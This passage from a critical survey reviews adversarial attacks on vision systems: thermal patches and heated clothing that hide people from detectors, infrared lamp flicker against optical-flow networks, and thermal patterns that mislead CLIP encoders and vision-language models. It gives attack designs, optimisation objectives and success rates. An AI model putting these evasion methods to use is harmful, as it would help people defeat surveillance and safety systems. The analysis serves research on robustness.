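The physical test used 232 images of people wearing the cold patches, at seven distances and against YOLOv3 only. The attack always succeeded up to 6 metres, then weakened to 85.29% at 8.4 metres as the person became smaller in the image. The overall rate was 92.59%. (The rates by distance average about 95%, so the two calculations must differ somehow.)

This is far above the 62% for YOLOv3 in the digital test, and the short distances may explain part of the gap. A physical test with a plain cold patch or a random layout would help explain the rest, but the paper reports neither. It also does not test the other eight detectors physically, and DETR might have given a very different result.

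The photographs show the patches inside a transparent raincoat so that readers can see them, but the researchers say opaque clothing would hide them. Twenty volunteers rated images from the physical tests on a 5-point scale, giving UPPA 3.60, the curved strips 3.20, HotCold Block 2.65 and the grid 2.55. The researchers attribute this to smooth edges that look like folds in clothing. A wider and finer version of the pattern raised the success rate in digital tests to 78%, but the researchers kept the smaller one, partly because wide cold areas are easier to notice.

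### Do smooth patterns break up heat features?

The paper argues that UPPA works because smooth, cold shapes interrupt the continuous warm outline of a body, which detectors rely on. It offers two kinds of evidence. In the first, the researchers changed the edges of the blocks and kept the rest. The published rates match counts out of 157 people, which makes them easier to compare:

| Edges | Success rate | People hidden |
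|---|---|---|
| Bézier curves | 62.42% | 98 |
| Another smooth curve (Catmull-Rom) | 59.24% | 93 |
| Bent lines | 53.50% | 84 |
| Straight lines | 52.23% | 82 |

Curved edges hid 16 more people than straight ones. This is some evidence that smoothness helps, but straight edges still achieved more than four fifths of the effect.

The second kind of evidence is a heat map of the parts of the image that activate the detector. On a clean image the activation centres on the torso, and with the patch it becomes weak and diffuse. But any successful hiding attack might produce a map like this, whether the patch was smooth, jagged or a plain rectangle, so the map shows that the detector missed the person but not why.

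If cold areas worked by contrasting with the warm body, changing their brightness should matter a lot. It did in the tests by Hu, Yao and colleagues, where success fell from 74% with nearly black blocks to 28% with blocks about as bright as the people. But it mattered much less for UPPA, whose success fell only from 62.42% with black blocks, the coldest (98 people hidden), to 51.59% with white blocks, the hottest (81 people hidden). Much of the effect may simply come from covering the torso.

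The search also helped less than the theory might suggest. Random search, which keeps the best of many random patterns, hid 87 people (55.41%). This result does not show how well a typical random pattern works. Differential evolution, another search method, hid 97, one fewer than the particle swarm.

The paper also reports that more flexible curves did much worse, with success rates of 39% to 47%, and takes this as a sign that these curves break the cold area into fragments. But more flexible Bézier curves can normally reproduce the simpler ones, so the search probably missed the best pattern, as it did with free pixels in the UCGP tests. The rates also match counts out of 143 people instead of 157, so the comparison may not use the same images.

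Smoothness is not necessary either. The insulating squares in the 3D-designed clothing and the blocky patterns by Chen and colleagues also worked well, and both beat random arrangements by wide margins. Comparing UPPA with a plain cold rectangle and a shuffled version of its own pattern, both with the same area as the original, would show whether its shape matters or only its size.

### Fooling two cameras at once

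A system with both thermal and colour cameras can still detect a person whom the thermal camera misses. To evade both cameras, an attacker needs one piece of clothing that works in both bands. The two goals conflict because the visible pattern needs freely chosen colours, but the materials that change the outgoing heat have colours of their own.

One solution is to lay a transparent film with low emissivity over a printed pattern. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* that such films cut transmitted light by 30%, which dulls the print. They instead divided the surface into small squares of either printed fabric or metal film. Each square of film adds some contrast to the thermal pattern but leaves the visible pattern with one fewer square whose colour can be chosen freely.

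The optimisation is awkward because each square must be either fabric or film, while colours vary continuously. At each step, the method fixes the material of a random 70% of the squares and adjusts only their colours. In the other 30%, it fixes the colours and adjusts the material. Without this alternation, the attack's success rate against the thermal detector in digital tests fell from 99.4% to 46.4%.

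Five volunteers wore the finished clothes, and the researchers tested 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images taken from all angles. Three of the detectors combined the two images, at an early, middle or late stage of processing. Of the other two, one used only the visible image and the other only the thermal image. On average, the clothes escaped detection in 71.0% of cases, compared with 14.2% for both ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern. Since film and print in a random arrangement did no better than ordinary clothes, the control strongly suggests that the attack's success depends on the arrangement.

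With separate detectors, the clothes evaded the visible-light detector in 61.2% of cases and the thermal detector in 64.4%. A guard alerted by either detector would miss the person only when both fail. Given these rates, both would fail in between 25.6% and 61.2% of cases, or about 39% if the failures are independent. Patterns made for the combined detectors fooled the separate pair in at most 1% of digital images. Zhu and colleagues solved this poor transfer by optimising against all the detector types at once.

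A more basic problem is that an attack on both kinds of camera is hard to conceal. Thermal patches can be hidden under a coat, out of the colour camera's view, but a pattern that fools the colour camera has to be on the outside, where people in the street will easily notice its bold colours and patches of metal film.

### Clothing that changes when heated

Long, Jiang and colleagues tried to ease this conflict by hiding the visible pattern until the wearer needs it. Their garment looks like a plain black T-shirt until a heater inside it warms the fabric to about 30 °C, which turns a black dye transparent and reveals a coloured pattern. The heated area has an optimised outline that appears as a warm shape in the thermal image, so one switch starts both the visible and the thermal attack within 50 seconds.

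The optimisation first chose the outline that best fooled a thermal detector, then chose colours within that outline to fool a visible-light detector. This order gives the thermal attack priority, since the colours have to fit a shape chosen for another purpose. Digital success rates, which varied by detector, were also higher on thermal images (80% to 89%) than on visible ones (38% to 54%), though each range comes from a different dataset. The researchers report success above 80% in physical tests.

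The shirt is inconspicuous only while it is switched off, because during the attack the pattern is visible to passers-by as well as to the camera. On a hot day or in strong sunlight, the black fabric could also warm past the 30 °C threshold and reveal the pattern without the heater.

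## Flickering infrared lamps against optical-flow networks

The attacks on sign readers and person detectors can succeed with a single image, but an optical-flow network compares two consecutive video frames. For each pixel in the first frame, it estimates how far that part of the scene has moved by the second. A moving person or car stands out against a still background as a patch of movement, which tracking and obstacle-avoidance software can use.

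You et al. tried to erase that patch by putting near-infrared lamps on a moving object and changing the lamps' brightness from frame to frame. Their experiments show that the lamps alter the output of two well-known flow networks, but do not show that an object would escape tracking.

### Brightness constancy

Classical flow methods assume that a point on an object looks equally bright in both frames. If I(x, y, t) is the brightness at a pixel, and the point there moves by u pixels horizontally and v vertically, then

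I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

For small movements, this is approximately

Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0

Iₓ and Iᵧ are the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. Iₜ is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel between the two frames. One equation cannot determine both u and v, so flow methods also assume that neighbouring pixels move together.

Suppose the brightness of a still surface rises by 10 units per pixel from left to right, and a lamp adds 20 units everywhere between two frames. Then 10u + 20 = 0, so u = −2, a false shift of 2 pixels to the left. Where the surface darkens from left to right at the same rate, the false shift is 2 pixels to the right. On an evenly coloured area, no movement satisfies the equation.

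The lamp could also hide real movement. If the same surface moves 2 pixels to the right, the brightness at each pixel drops by 20 units. A lamp that adds 20 units cancels this drop, and the equation gives a speed of zero. But the cancellation works only for that speed and that brightness gradient, so one lamp could not hide the movement of a whole patterned object.

Modern networks rely less on this assumption. PWC-Net (2017) compares learned features instead of raw brightness, because shadows and lighting change the raw images. RAFT (2020) is trained with the colours and brightness of the two images changed independently in 20% of cases, so its training includes pairs of frames that don't match in brightness. The equation explains why flicker might cause errors, but it can't predict how large they would be in these networks.

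Ordinary flicker can disturb some optical-flow methods, for instance at concerts or when a camera is not synchronised with artificial lighting. *A qualitative investigation of optical flow algorithms for video denoising* (2022) found that flicker affected even a classical method designed to resist brightness changes, while three other methods coped fairly well. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a deliberate flicker attack on networks that recognise actions in videos. The attack shifts the colour of the whole frame by an amount that changes from frame to frame, which an attacker can do with a simple LED.

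### From a slow search to fast flicker

You and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on the real equipment to search for effective brightness levels for the nine lamps. They saved the best levels for each position of the plate along its track.

This search is far too slow for a moving target, because a camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network on the saved results to quickly produce the lamps' next brightness levels from their current ones.

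The small network receives no image, so it cannot adjust to the object's position, its speed or the brightness of the room. It should always produce the same sequence from the same starting levels, so a stored list would work equally well. "Real-time" here means only that the lamps keep up with the camera. The attacker also needs to know the camera's frame rate, and the researchers tested only one frame rate.

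They suggest that a thief in a jewellery shop or a driver avoiding the traffic police could use the attack. Both examples assume a camera without an infrared-cut filter. Many surveillance cameras use such a filter during the day, so a camera in a brightly lit shop might not record the lamps.

### The three terms of the objective

The genetic algorithm tries to maximise

α × invisibility + β × imperceptibility + flash

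where α and β set the weights of the first two terms, which, as noted earlier, describe the network's output and not what people see.

The invisibility score is supposed to approach 1 when the flow is blank, meaning the network detects no movement. But the printed formula divides the size of the flow by the size of the image, so a blank flow scores 0 and the score can exceed 1. The researchers may have instead measured the average brightness of the colour image commonly used to display flow, in which white means no movement. That would fit their description, but they do not say so.

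The imperceptibility score is 1 minus the average variance of the flow within small windows. Chaotic flow varies a lot, so it would score low, although You and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of chaotic flow. A high score is not evidence that the network has made a mistake, because a correct estimate of perfectly even movement scores 1, as does a blank flow.

Flash is the average change in the lamps' brightness since the previous frame. If all nine lamps go from 0.2 to 0.8 of full power, flash is 0.6. This term rewards flicker whether or not it affects the flow network, and switching every lamp fully on and off would give the maximum of 1.

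The researchers removed the terms one at a time to see how much each contributed. Without the flash term, the invisibility score for PWC-Net fell from 0.907 to 0.882. For RAFT, the table gives 1.869, which is impossible if the maximum is 1. It is probably a misprint for 0.869, since the text reports a drop of about 3% and the score with all three terms was 0.900. Removing either of the other terms lowered the score by only 0.006 to 0.013, about as much as the measurements varied.

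The amount of flicker may therefore matter more than the pattern. You et al. tested no other attack, reasoning that none used the same physical set-up, but they could have tried steady lamps, random levels or plain on-off blinking on their own equipment. Without such a control, it is unclear whether the genetic algorithm did any better than blinking would have.

### What the scores show

RAFT starts with a rough estimate of the movement and refines it step by step. The researchers varied the number of steps, and this is the only test for which they give a table of scores with and without the attack. The invisibility scores include:

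| Refinement steps | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| 9 | 0.813 | 0.935 |
| 12 | 0.820 | 0.919 |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.912 |

The scores without an attack are already high, probably because most of the picture is motionless background. If 1 means a blank flow, the attack at 12 steps closed 0.099 of the 0.180 gap between the no-attack score and 1, or 55%. Nearly half of the apparent movement remained, which might be enough for a tracker to follow. Across all eleven settings, the attack closed between 35% and 65% of the gap.

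In the speed test, RAFT's score fell from 0.929 at 6 cm/s to 0.838 at 33 cm/s, and PWC-Net's results were almost identical. You et al. conclude that the attack works better on slow objects. But a slow object produces less flow anyway. At 30 frames a second, the plate moved 2 millimetres between frames at the lowest speed and 11 millimetres at the highest, so the score would probably have fallen even with the lamps off.

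The distance test has the opposite problem. Between 30 and 120 cm, the score for RAFT fell only from 0.896 to 0.853, which the researchers take as a sign that the attack suits a wide range of settings. With the same lens, a plate four times as far away covers a sixteenth of the area in the image and moves a quarter as many pixels. If the score is an average over the whole picture, it should rise with distance even without an attack. The slight fall suggests that the lamps became less effective with distance.

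The researchers tested the effect of ambient light by putting the equipment in a dark box with adjustable lights. When the light was below 0.3 of its maximum, RAFT and PWC-Net could barely follow the plate even without an attack, and the lamps made the flow random instead of blank. The attack worked best between 0.3 and 0.7. Above that, the ambient light began to overpower the infrared. These levels are relative to the lights in the box, so they do not show whether the attack would work in daylight.

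The track moved the plate at a known speed, so the researchers could have measured the effect more directly by calculating the true flow and reporting the networks' error in pixels. They also could have run a tracker on the output to see whether it lost the plate. The lamps might make the object easier for some systems to find. A simple motion detector looks for changes in brightness between frames, so flashing lights would probably trigger it, and a guard watching the camera feed would also see them.

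### Printed patches and how to stop them

Earlier physical attacks on flow networks used unchanging patterns. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, pasted a small patch into both frames and optimised it to reverse the direction of the estimated flow. They measured the end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true movement.

On driving footage, a patch covering about 2% of the image raised the error of FlowNetC, an early network, from 14.56 to 82.41 pixels, while PWC-Net's rose only from 11.03 to 11.86. A patch covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb FlowNetC's flow estimates in up to half of it. A printed version also worked in front of a real camera. Its effect disappeared when a person covered it, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the errors.

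Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, traced the weakness to the layer where FlowNetC matches regions between two frames. The patches contain repeated patterns, which match in many places. FlowNetC compares regions only 31 pixels wide, so a region inside a large patch may contain nothing to show which match is right.

To test this explanation, they drew a patch of black and white stripes by hand, with no optimisation. At the worst position in the image, it raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 46.12 pixels. They then added layers that widened the regions to 103 pixels and retrained the network with a better procedure. The same patch now raised the error only from 9.95 to 13.08.

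The new training might explain some of this improvement, but a second experiment suggests that the architecture also matters. Schrodi and colleagues gave RAFT the narrow front end of FlowNetC, removed a part that supplies wider context, and trained it in RAFT's usual way. With the striped patch at the worst position, the modified network's error was 19.12 pixels, compared with 8.69 for the normal RAFT.

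Most modern networks already have wide enough regions. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) found that patches optimised against each network changed FlowNetC's flow outside the patch by 73.74 pixels on average, but RAFT's by only 0.33. They also tested two defences that find and remove patches. Both made RAFT worse, and one raised its error on clean images from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels because it erased useful detail. These defences look for sharp changes in brightness within a single frame, so they are not designed to detect flicker.

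### Would the same remedy work against changing light?

Comparing wider regions helps against stripes because the regions include surroundings that help identify the correct match among many. Flicker is a different problem because the surface may look so different in the two frames that nothing matches well. Unlit surroundings could still help if the lamps cover only part of an object. But wide regions are not enough by themselves, since RAFT already compares regions 106 pixels wide and PWC-Net 631, and the lamps changed the output of both.

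A wider view may not be an advantage when the light changes. In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared a network that searches the whole image for matches with one that has a more limited view. The network with the limited view was more stable under changes in lighting, while the whole-image network was more stable under noise and blur. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wider view.

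Yi and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to flicker. They took pairs of frames from driving footage and brightened or darkened only one frame of each pair, at five strengths, by up to a factor of four. SEA-RAFT and DPFlow are newer networks. These are the average errors in pixels for versions that had not trained on this footage:

| Network | Error on unaltered frames | Added error, one frame brighter | Added error, one frame darker |
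|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| SEA-RAFT | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| DPFlow | 3.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Both changes break brightness constancy, but only brightening did much harm. Yi and colleagues explain that brightening saturates the bright areas and destroys the detail needed for matching, while darkening preserves more of it. This casts doubt on You and colleagues' explanation that their lamps work by making the surface's brightness differ between frames. The lamps may instead work mainly by washing out the surface. The comparison is imperfect, because the lamps light only the object while Yi and colleagues changed the whole frame.

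The differences between networks suggest that this weakness is avoidable. After further training on clean driving footage, DPFlow's error rose by only 0.4 pixels when one frame was brighter. The same kind of training made RAFT more accurate on unaltered frames but more vulnerable to the brightness change, which raised its error by 5.8 pixels.

Other recent tests are less relevant to flicker. In *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), changing the brightness of a video shifted RAFT's estimates by 0.92 pixels on average, compared with 42.41 for simulated rain. But the brightness changes in that test are consistent over time, and it leaves out dynamic lighting. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes an attack that alters only the first of two frames, as a lamp might. But that attack can adjust every pixel separately,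 which nine lamps cannot do.

A more direct remedy is to match features that stay the same when the light changes. In *Breaking of brightness consistency in optical flow with a lightweight CNN network*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to produce such features and used them in a classical method that tracks selected points. It runs at 190 frames a second on an onboard processor. They designed it for natural changes in lighting, and an attacker could still search for a flicker that disturbs the learned features. *WiFlow* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating movement from WiFi signals, which infrared lamps do not affect.

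## Thermal patterns against infrared vision-language models

A person detector can miss people or find people who are not there. An infrared vision-language model can make many more kinds of mistake, because it can name the objects in a thermal image, describe the scene or answer questions about it. In 2026, researchers used thermal patterns to disrupt all three tasks. They mostly attacked the part of the model that turns the image into numbers, and nearly all their tests were digital.

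### How CLIP compares images with text

That part is often a version of CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training on captioned pictures adjusts the encoders until a picture and its caption have vectors that point in similar directions.

To classify a thermal image, the user writes a phrase for each possible label. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *InfraQR*, used the form "a thermal photo of a" followed by the object's name. CLIP then scores each phrase t against the image x:

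s = f(x) · g(t) / (|f(x)| |g(t)|)

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the phrase with the highest score gives the label.

Small changes in the angle can cause large changes in the label probabilities. Suppose an image scores 0.27 for "person" and 0.24 for "dog". OpenAI's CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so with only these two labels, "person" gets 95%. If a patch lowers the first score to 0.25 and raises the second to 0.26, "person" drops to 27%.

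The user can change the labels without retraining the model, so an attack's success rate depends partly on which labels the researchers chose. The model can misclassify a person wearing a patch in more ways with 80 labels than with two.

### From the image encoder to captions and answers

LLaVA, a widely used open model, connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a small network. The language model receives the encoder's vectors, not the pixels. If a patch makes the vectors for a person resemble those for an animal, the language model has no other image data to correct the mistake.

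A patch that always changes the classification label might still spoil only some of LLaVA's captions. Classification relies on one vector that summarises the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives several hundred vectors, each tied to a small region. Some of these may describe the scene well even when the summary vector is misleading.

### What UCGP optimises

UCGP is a grid of cold curves that Hu and colleagues hid under a coat. They searched for a pattern that would make patched people unlike those the model normally processes, without targeting any particular wrong label.

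Hu and colleagues first ran clean images of people through the encoder. They computed the average vector μ and the main directions in which the vectors vary, for instance because of pose, size or thermal contrast. These directions form the columns of a matrix U. For a patched image with vector z′, the search tries to increase

r = |(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)|²

The matrix I − UUᵀ removes any movement along the directions in which clean images of people normally vary and keeps the rest. Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, and clean images vary only in the first two. A patch that moves an image by (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) from the average scores 0.1² = 0.01. Another that moves it by (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.4² = 0.16, although the total movement is smaller. The first patch mostly imitates an ordinary change, such as a new pose, which the model already accepts as a person.

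A second term scrambles the images' neighbourhoods. For each clean image i, Hu and colleagues calculate how close every other image j is and turn the closeness into shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. They do the same for the patched images to get Qᵢⱼ, and the search tries to increase the average over all images of

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

If an image's two neighbours have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 before the patch and 0.5 each afterwards, the sum is about 0.37. If the patch moves every image by the same amount, the distances stay the same and the sum is 0. The term therefore rewards patches whose effect varies from person to person. Hu and colleagues added it because a few very large movements could otherwise dominate the average of r.

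Both terms contributed. On OpenAI CLIP, the success rate was 94.33% with both, 68.33% without the neighbourhood term and 35.00% without the first term.

The attacker needs the encoder's output vectors but not its weights, gradients or training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is more access than ordinary online services give, since they return only text or labels. An attacker could compute the vectors with a public version of CLIP instead, but the victim may have adapted its own copy to infrared, and the attack would then have to transfer from the public model to the victim's.

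### UCGP's success and transfer

The digital tests used 300 images of people and 80 possible labels. Hu and colleagues made a separate universal patch for each of four encoders and compared it with three older thermal patterns, adapted to the same task. They also tried the patches on four collections of real thermal images. The last column below averages those four results:

| Encoder | UCGP | Best older pattern | UCGP on real thermal images |
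|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 22.67% | 98.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67% | 34.00% | 21.7% |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.33% | 20.67% | 34.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00% | 27.67% | 31.7% |

The impressive 94% figure applies to the most vulnerable encoder. On OpenCLIP, nearly two thirds of the effect disappeared when the images changed. Some of the collections of real images were probably very small, since several results on one driving dataset match fractions such as 4 of 27 or 5 of 22.

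The published examples include people labelled as zebras and giraffes. A grid of dark curves may look somewhat like an animal's patterned coat, in which case the patch both adds evidence for an animal and hides evidence for a person. Hu and colleagues also made patches for other objects on OpenAI CLIP, and these worked on 98.67% of dogs, 61.00% of cars and 56.00% of bicycles. The researchers suggest that a small patch leaves more of a large, rigid object's features uncovered.

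Transfer between encoders was weak. Each row below is the encoder used to design the patch, and each column is the encoder attacked:

| Designed on | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 14.53% | 51.15% | 13.95% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.75% | 61.67% | 11.38% | 15.56% |
| Meta-CLIP | 9.43% | 9.94% | 34.33% | 12.34% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.60% | 5.74% | 19.53% | 48.33% |

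The twelve transfer rates, each measured on an encoder the patch was not designed on, average 21%. Hu and colleagues report higher averages because they include the encoder on which they designed the patch. Random layouts fooled the four encoders in 2% to 5% of images, so the lowest transfer rates are only slightly better than chance.

Meta-CLIP may appear the most robust only because the search found a weak patch for it. The patch designed on OpenAI CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP more often than its own patch did. A patch designed for Meta-CLIP on a different dataset also did better, succeeding on 70% of images from the original dataset, though the images tested may not have been the same ones. A better search would have found a stronger patch, so the 34% success rate is closer to a minimum than to a measure of Meta-CLIP's resistance.

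### UCGP's effect on language and in physical tests

Hu and colleagues tested how UCGP affected captioning and question answering in six combinations of image encoder and language model from the LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP families. By GPT-5's scoring, UCGP lowered caption scores by 15.24 to 19.52 points out of 100 and the share of correct answers by 15.54 to 22.55 percentage points.

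These drops are substantial, but UCGP's advantage over older patterns was much smaller than in classification. With InstructBLIP, UCGP lowered the caption score by 19.52 points, while the older straight grid lowered it by 13.74. With OpenFlamingo, UCGP lowered the share of correct answers by 19.53 points, while a pattern of hot and cold blocks lowered it by 15.82. Much of the harm to captions and answers may come from putting any conspicuous pattern on the person.

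Fooling the classifier more often did not lead to worse captions. UCGP fooled OpenAI CLIP about twice as often as EVA-CLIP, yet the models built on EVA-CLIP lost 18.40 and 19.52 caption points, as much as those built on OpenAI CLIP. Encoder errors can affect the caption, but the classification success rate is a poor predictor of how much.

In the physical tests, Hu and colleagues used the digital pattern without optimising it again. The attack succeeded in 70.76% of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and in 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. However, these tests apparently used only OpenAI CLIP, the encoder that UCGP fools most easily. Hu and colleagues report no physical success rate for a random cold patch, and no error rate for the same people without a patch. For captions and answers, they show examples from the physical tests but no overall scores.

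### A QR-like pattern that favours one label

Chen and colleagues use a QR-code pattern to try to make the model output a chosen label ("dog", "car" or "bicycle"). They call the pattern a trigger, a term often used for a signal that activates a hidden flaw planted during training. Their pattern is an ordinary adversarial perturbation, found by a new search for each image and target, and the attack involves no tampering with training.

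The pattern is a 21-by-21 grid of cells. The large squares in three corners, the lines between them and the border stay fixed, as in a real QR code. The search sets each remaining cell to −1, 0 or +1, which makes that part of the image darker ("cold"), leaves it unchanged or makes it brighter ("hot"). The program also blurs the cells and rounds their corners so that they stand out less.

The main part of the loss is

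L = [c − s_target + m]₊ + β[s_source − s_target + m′]₊

where s_source is the score of the correct label, c is the highest score among the other wrong labels, and m and m′ are safety margins. The sign [ ]₊ means that negative values count as zero. The weight β sets how much the search concentrates on beating the correct label.

Suppose the target label "dog" scores 0.22, the correct label "person" scores 0.27, and the best other label scores 0.24. With both margins at 0.01 and β = 1, the loss is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. A patch that lowers "person" to 0.20 removes the 0.06 term, but the loss stays at 0.03 because "dog" still trails the other label. UCGP would already have succeeded at that point.

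Two more terms keep the share of hot and cold cells near a set value and penalize isolated cells. The remaining terms in the loss are the limits on pixel change and structural similarity described earlier.

The search first adjusts whole zones of cells, then single cells, and then refines brightness and blur. With the default settings, these three stages score about 2,480 candidates for each image and target. A last stage changes a few cells at a time and keeps only improvements.

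The attack produced the chosen label in 34.28% of cases on average, across four encoders and three targets. Rates ranged from 24.79% to 42.95%, with little difference between the encoders' averages. The best of three adapted thermal patterns, again a grid, reached 13.87%. Chen and colleagues write that the method "reliably redirects" the model, but it failed in about two thirds of cases. Its success rate was still far above the roughly 3% expected if each error were equally likely to land on any of the 29 wrong labels in a set of 30.

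Chen and colleagues then gave the altered images to six captioning and question-answering models that they had not used in the search. They measured how often the outputs kept the meaning of the clean ones:

| Task | QR-like pattern | Adapted grid |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, average of six models | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Captions, lowest and highest | 29.6% to 67.0% | 35.8% to 67.9% |
| Answers, average of six models | 45.7% | 53.5% |
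| Answers, lowest and highest | 35.8% to 66.2% | 44.0% to 67.9% |

The QR-like pattern produced its target label about two and a half times as often as the grid, but the two patterns disrupted captions almost equally. The table counts any change of meaning, not just changes towards the target. Chen and colleagues show captions and answers that mention the target, but they don't report how often this happened. The attack's ability to produce a chosen error is therefore established only for classification.

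All these tests were digital. A physical version would have to keep the pattern's faint contrasts in a real scene, viewed through a camera that rescales every frame.

### Patches beside the object and attacks on two cameras

A patch can change the label without covering the person or object. In *InfraQR*, another digital attack, Li and colleagues put a QR-like square at the edge of the image, covering less than 3% of its area. They made a new pattern for each image using the encoder's gradients, so the attacker had much more access to the model than in the other QR-code attack.

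OpenAI CLIP's accuracy fell from 98.67% to 0.70%, and EVA-CLIP's from 98.33% to 62.40%. Three older thermal patterns in the same positions lowered accuracy by at most 15.62 percentage points on any of the four encoders tested. The errors therefore came mostly from the pattern inside the square, not from covering part of the image.

The captions again changed much less than the labels. On a scale where the clean caption scores 100, the attack lowered consistency by 7.50 to 33.03 points. An older pattern of curves lowered it slightly more on two of the six models. The attack was more effective against question answering when Li and colleagues designed the pattern for a specific question and answer. This lowered the share of correct answers by 11.10 to 16.60 points, more than any older pattern did. The attacker has to know the question in advance, which is realistic if the system is always given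 the same question, such as whether a person is present, but not if an operator can ask anything.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked visible and infrared models together. Their patch has the same shape in both images but different shading, and an attack counts as a success only if both models name the wrong object. It succeeded in 68% to 77% of cases, depending on the encoder. Patches from a plain random search reached 54% to 65%, so the shape family accounts for most of the success. They tested the patch digitally, and nobody has shown that one material could produce the required shading in both bands.

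EVA-CLIP, which resisted UCGP and the edge patch fairly well, misread the infrared image in 80% of cases here. No encoder was robust to all of these attacks.

### Imitating warm air in remote-sensing images

The attacks so far add a compact pattern. *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead covers the whole of each aerial or satellite image with the same faint texture, which is meant to resemble the effect of turbulent air mixing warm and cool regions.

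In slightly simplified form, the change to each pixel is

δ = ε · tanh(aP + 0.6R) · G

P is a fixed, computer-generated airflow pattern, R is a smooth adjustment that the optimiser controls, and a is an adjustable strength. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and G limits the change to places where the airflow pattern is strong. The maximum change ε is 100 of 255 brightness levels, but the average change in the main example was about 3.4 levels.

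The optimiser uses the gradients of one CLIP encoder. It lowers the encoder's confidence in its original label while keeping δ correlated with P. (The main text prints a formula that would make the correct caption more likely, but the appendix gives the loss that the program actually used.)

A high correlation shows only that the texture resembles the chosen template. Real turbulence bends light, which shifts and blurs parts of the image, and the effect changes from moment to moment. AirflowAttack instead adds a fixed brightness pattern, so the template only roughly imitates turbulence.

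On 9,720 images, the texture changed the predicted scene in 48.5% of cases on average across five encoders. The most effective simple disturbance, simulated stripes from a faulty sensor, averaged 37.0%. A changed prediction is not necessarily a new mistake, because the original may already have been wrong.

The texture transferred to other encoders much better than UCGP did. It succeeded in 54.2% of images on the encoder used to design it and in 47.9% to 51.7% on three others of the same size and basic design. On a larger encoder, it succeeded in 38.3%, hardly more than the 36.9% for simulated turbulence. The texture may therefore transfer well only to similar encoders. Covering the whole image probably also helps it transfer.

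Much of the effect needed no optimisation. In a smaller test, the unmodified airflow pattern changed 38.5% of predictions, compared with 47.9% for the optimised texture. Removing the term that keeps the texture close to the airflow pattern barely changed the rate, which was 48.0%. The resemblance to warm air therefore did not make the attack stronger, although it might make the texture look more natural.

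Su and colleagues next tested six language models on 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of scenes named correctly:

| Model | Clean | AirflowAttack | Simulated turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.24 | 21.83 | 21.59 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.66 | 14.63 | 16.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.46 | 16.22 | 14.39 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.54 | 16.22 | 16.71 |
| GeoChat | 24.27 | 19.39 | 19.76 |
| H2RSVLM | 24.27 | 20.37 | 18.78 |

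The attacks made every model worse, though all performed poorly even without them. Simulated turbulence did as much harm on average as AirflowAttack's optimised texture. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen2.5-VL's outputs, simulated turbulence had the higher raw attack score, 30.1 against 18.0. AirflowAttack came first only after Su and colleagues divided the scores by the average change to the image, so its advantage against vision-language models is that it does similar harm with less distortion.

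They also report that the attack raised Qwen2.5-VL's score for naming infrared cues from 86.59% to 94.43%. They argue that the model mistook the texture for real thermal evidence. But the four simple disturbances raised the score to between 93.90% and 94.07%, so the effect is not specific to airflow. The question also listed the cues to look for, such as bright structures and dark regions, so a model could score well by repeating them.

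Su and colleagues did not physically produce any thermal patterns. They suggest that controlled heat sources might work, but an attacker would have to create a particular pattern across an entire landscape, as seen from above. Altering the image file is much more plausible.

### Older models and synthetic images

Chengyin Hu and Jiahuan Long co-authored all five studies, which share many models, baselines and test methods. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

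Most of the language models date from 2023 or early 2024 and have between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, is the main exception. The results are still relevant to some new systems because developers reuse older encoders. *Thermo-VL* (2026), for example, describes a new model for thermal images that uses CLIP ViT-L/14, the same type of encoder that UCGP fooled most often.

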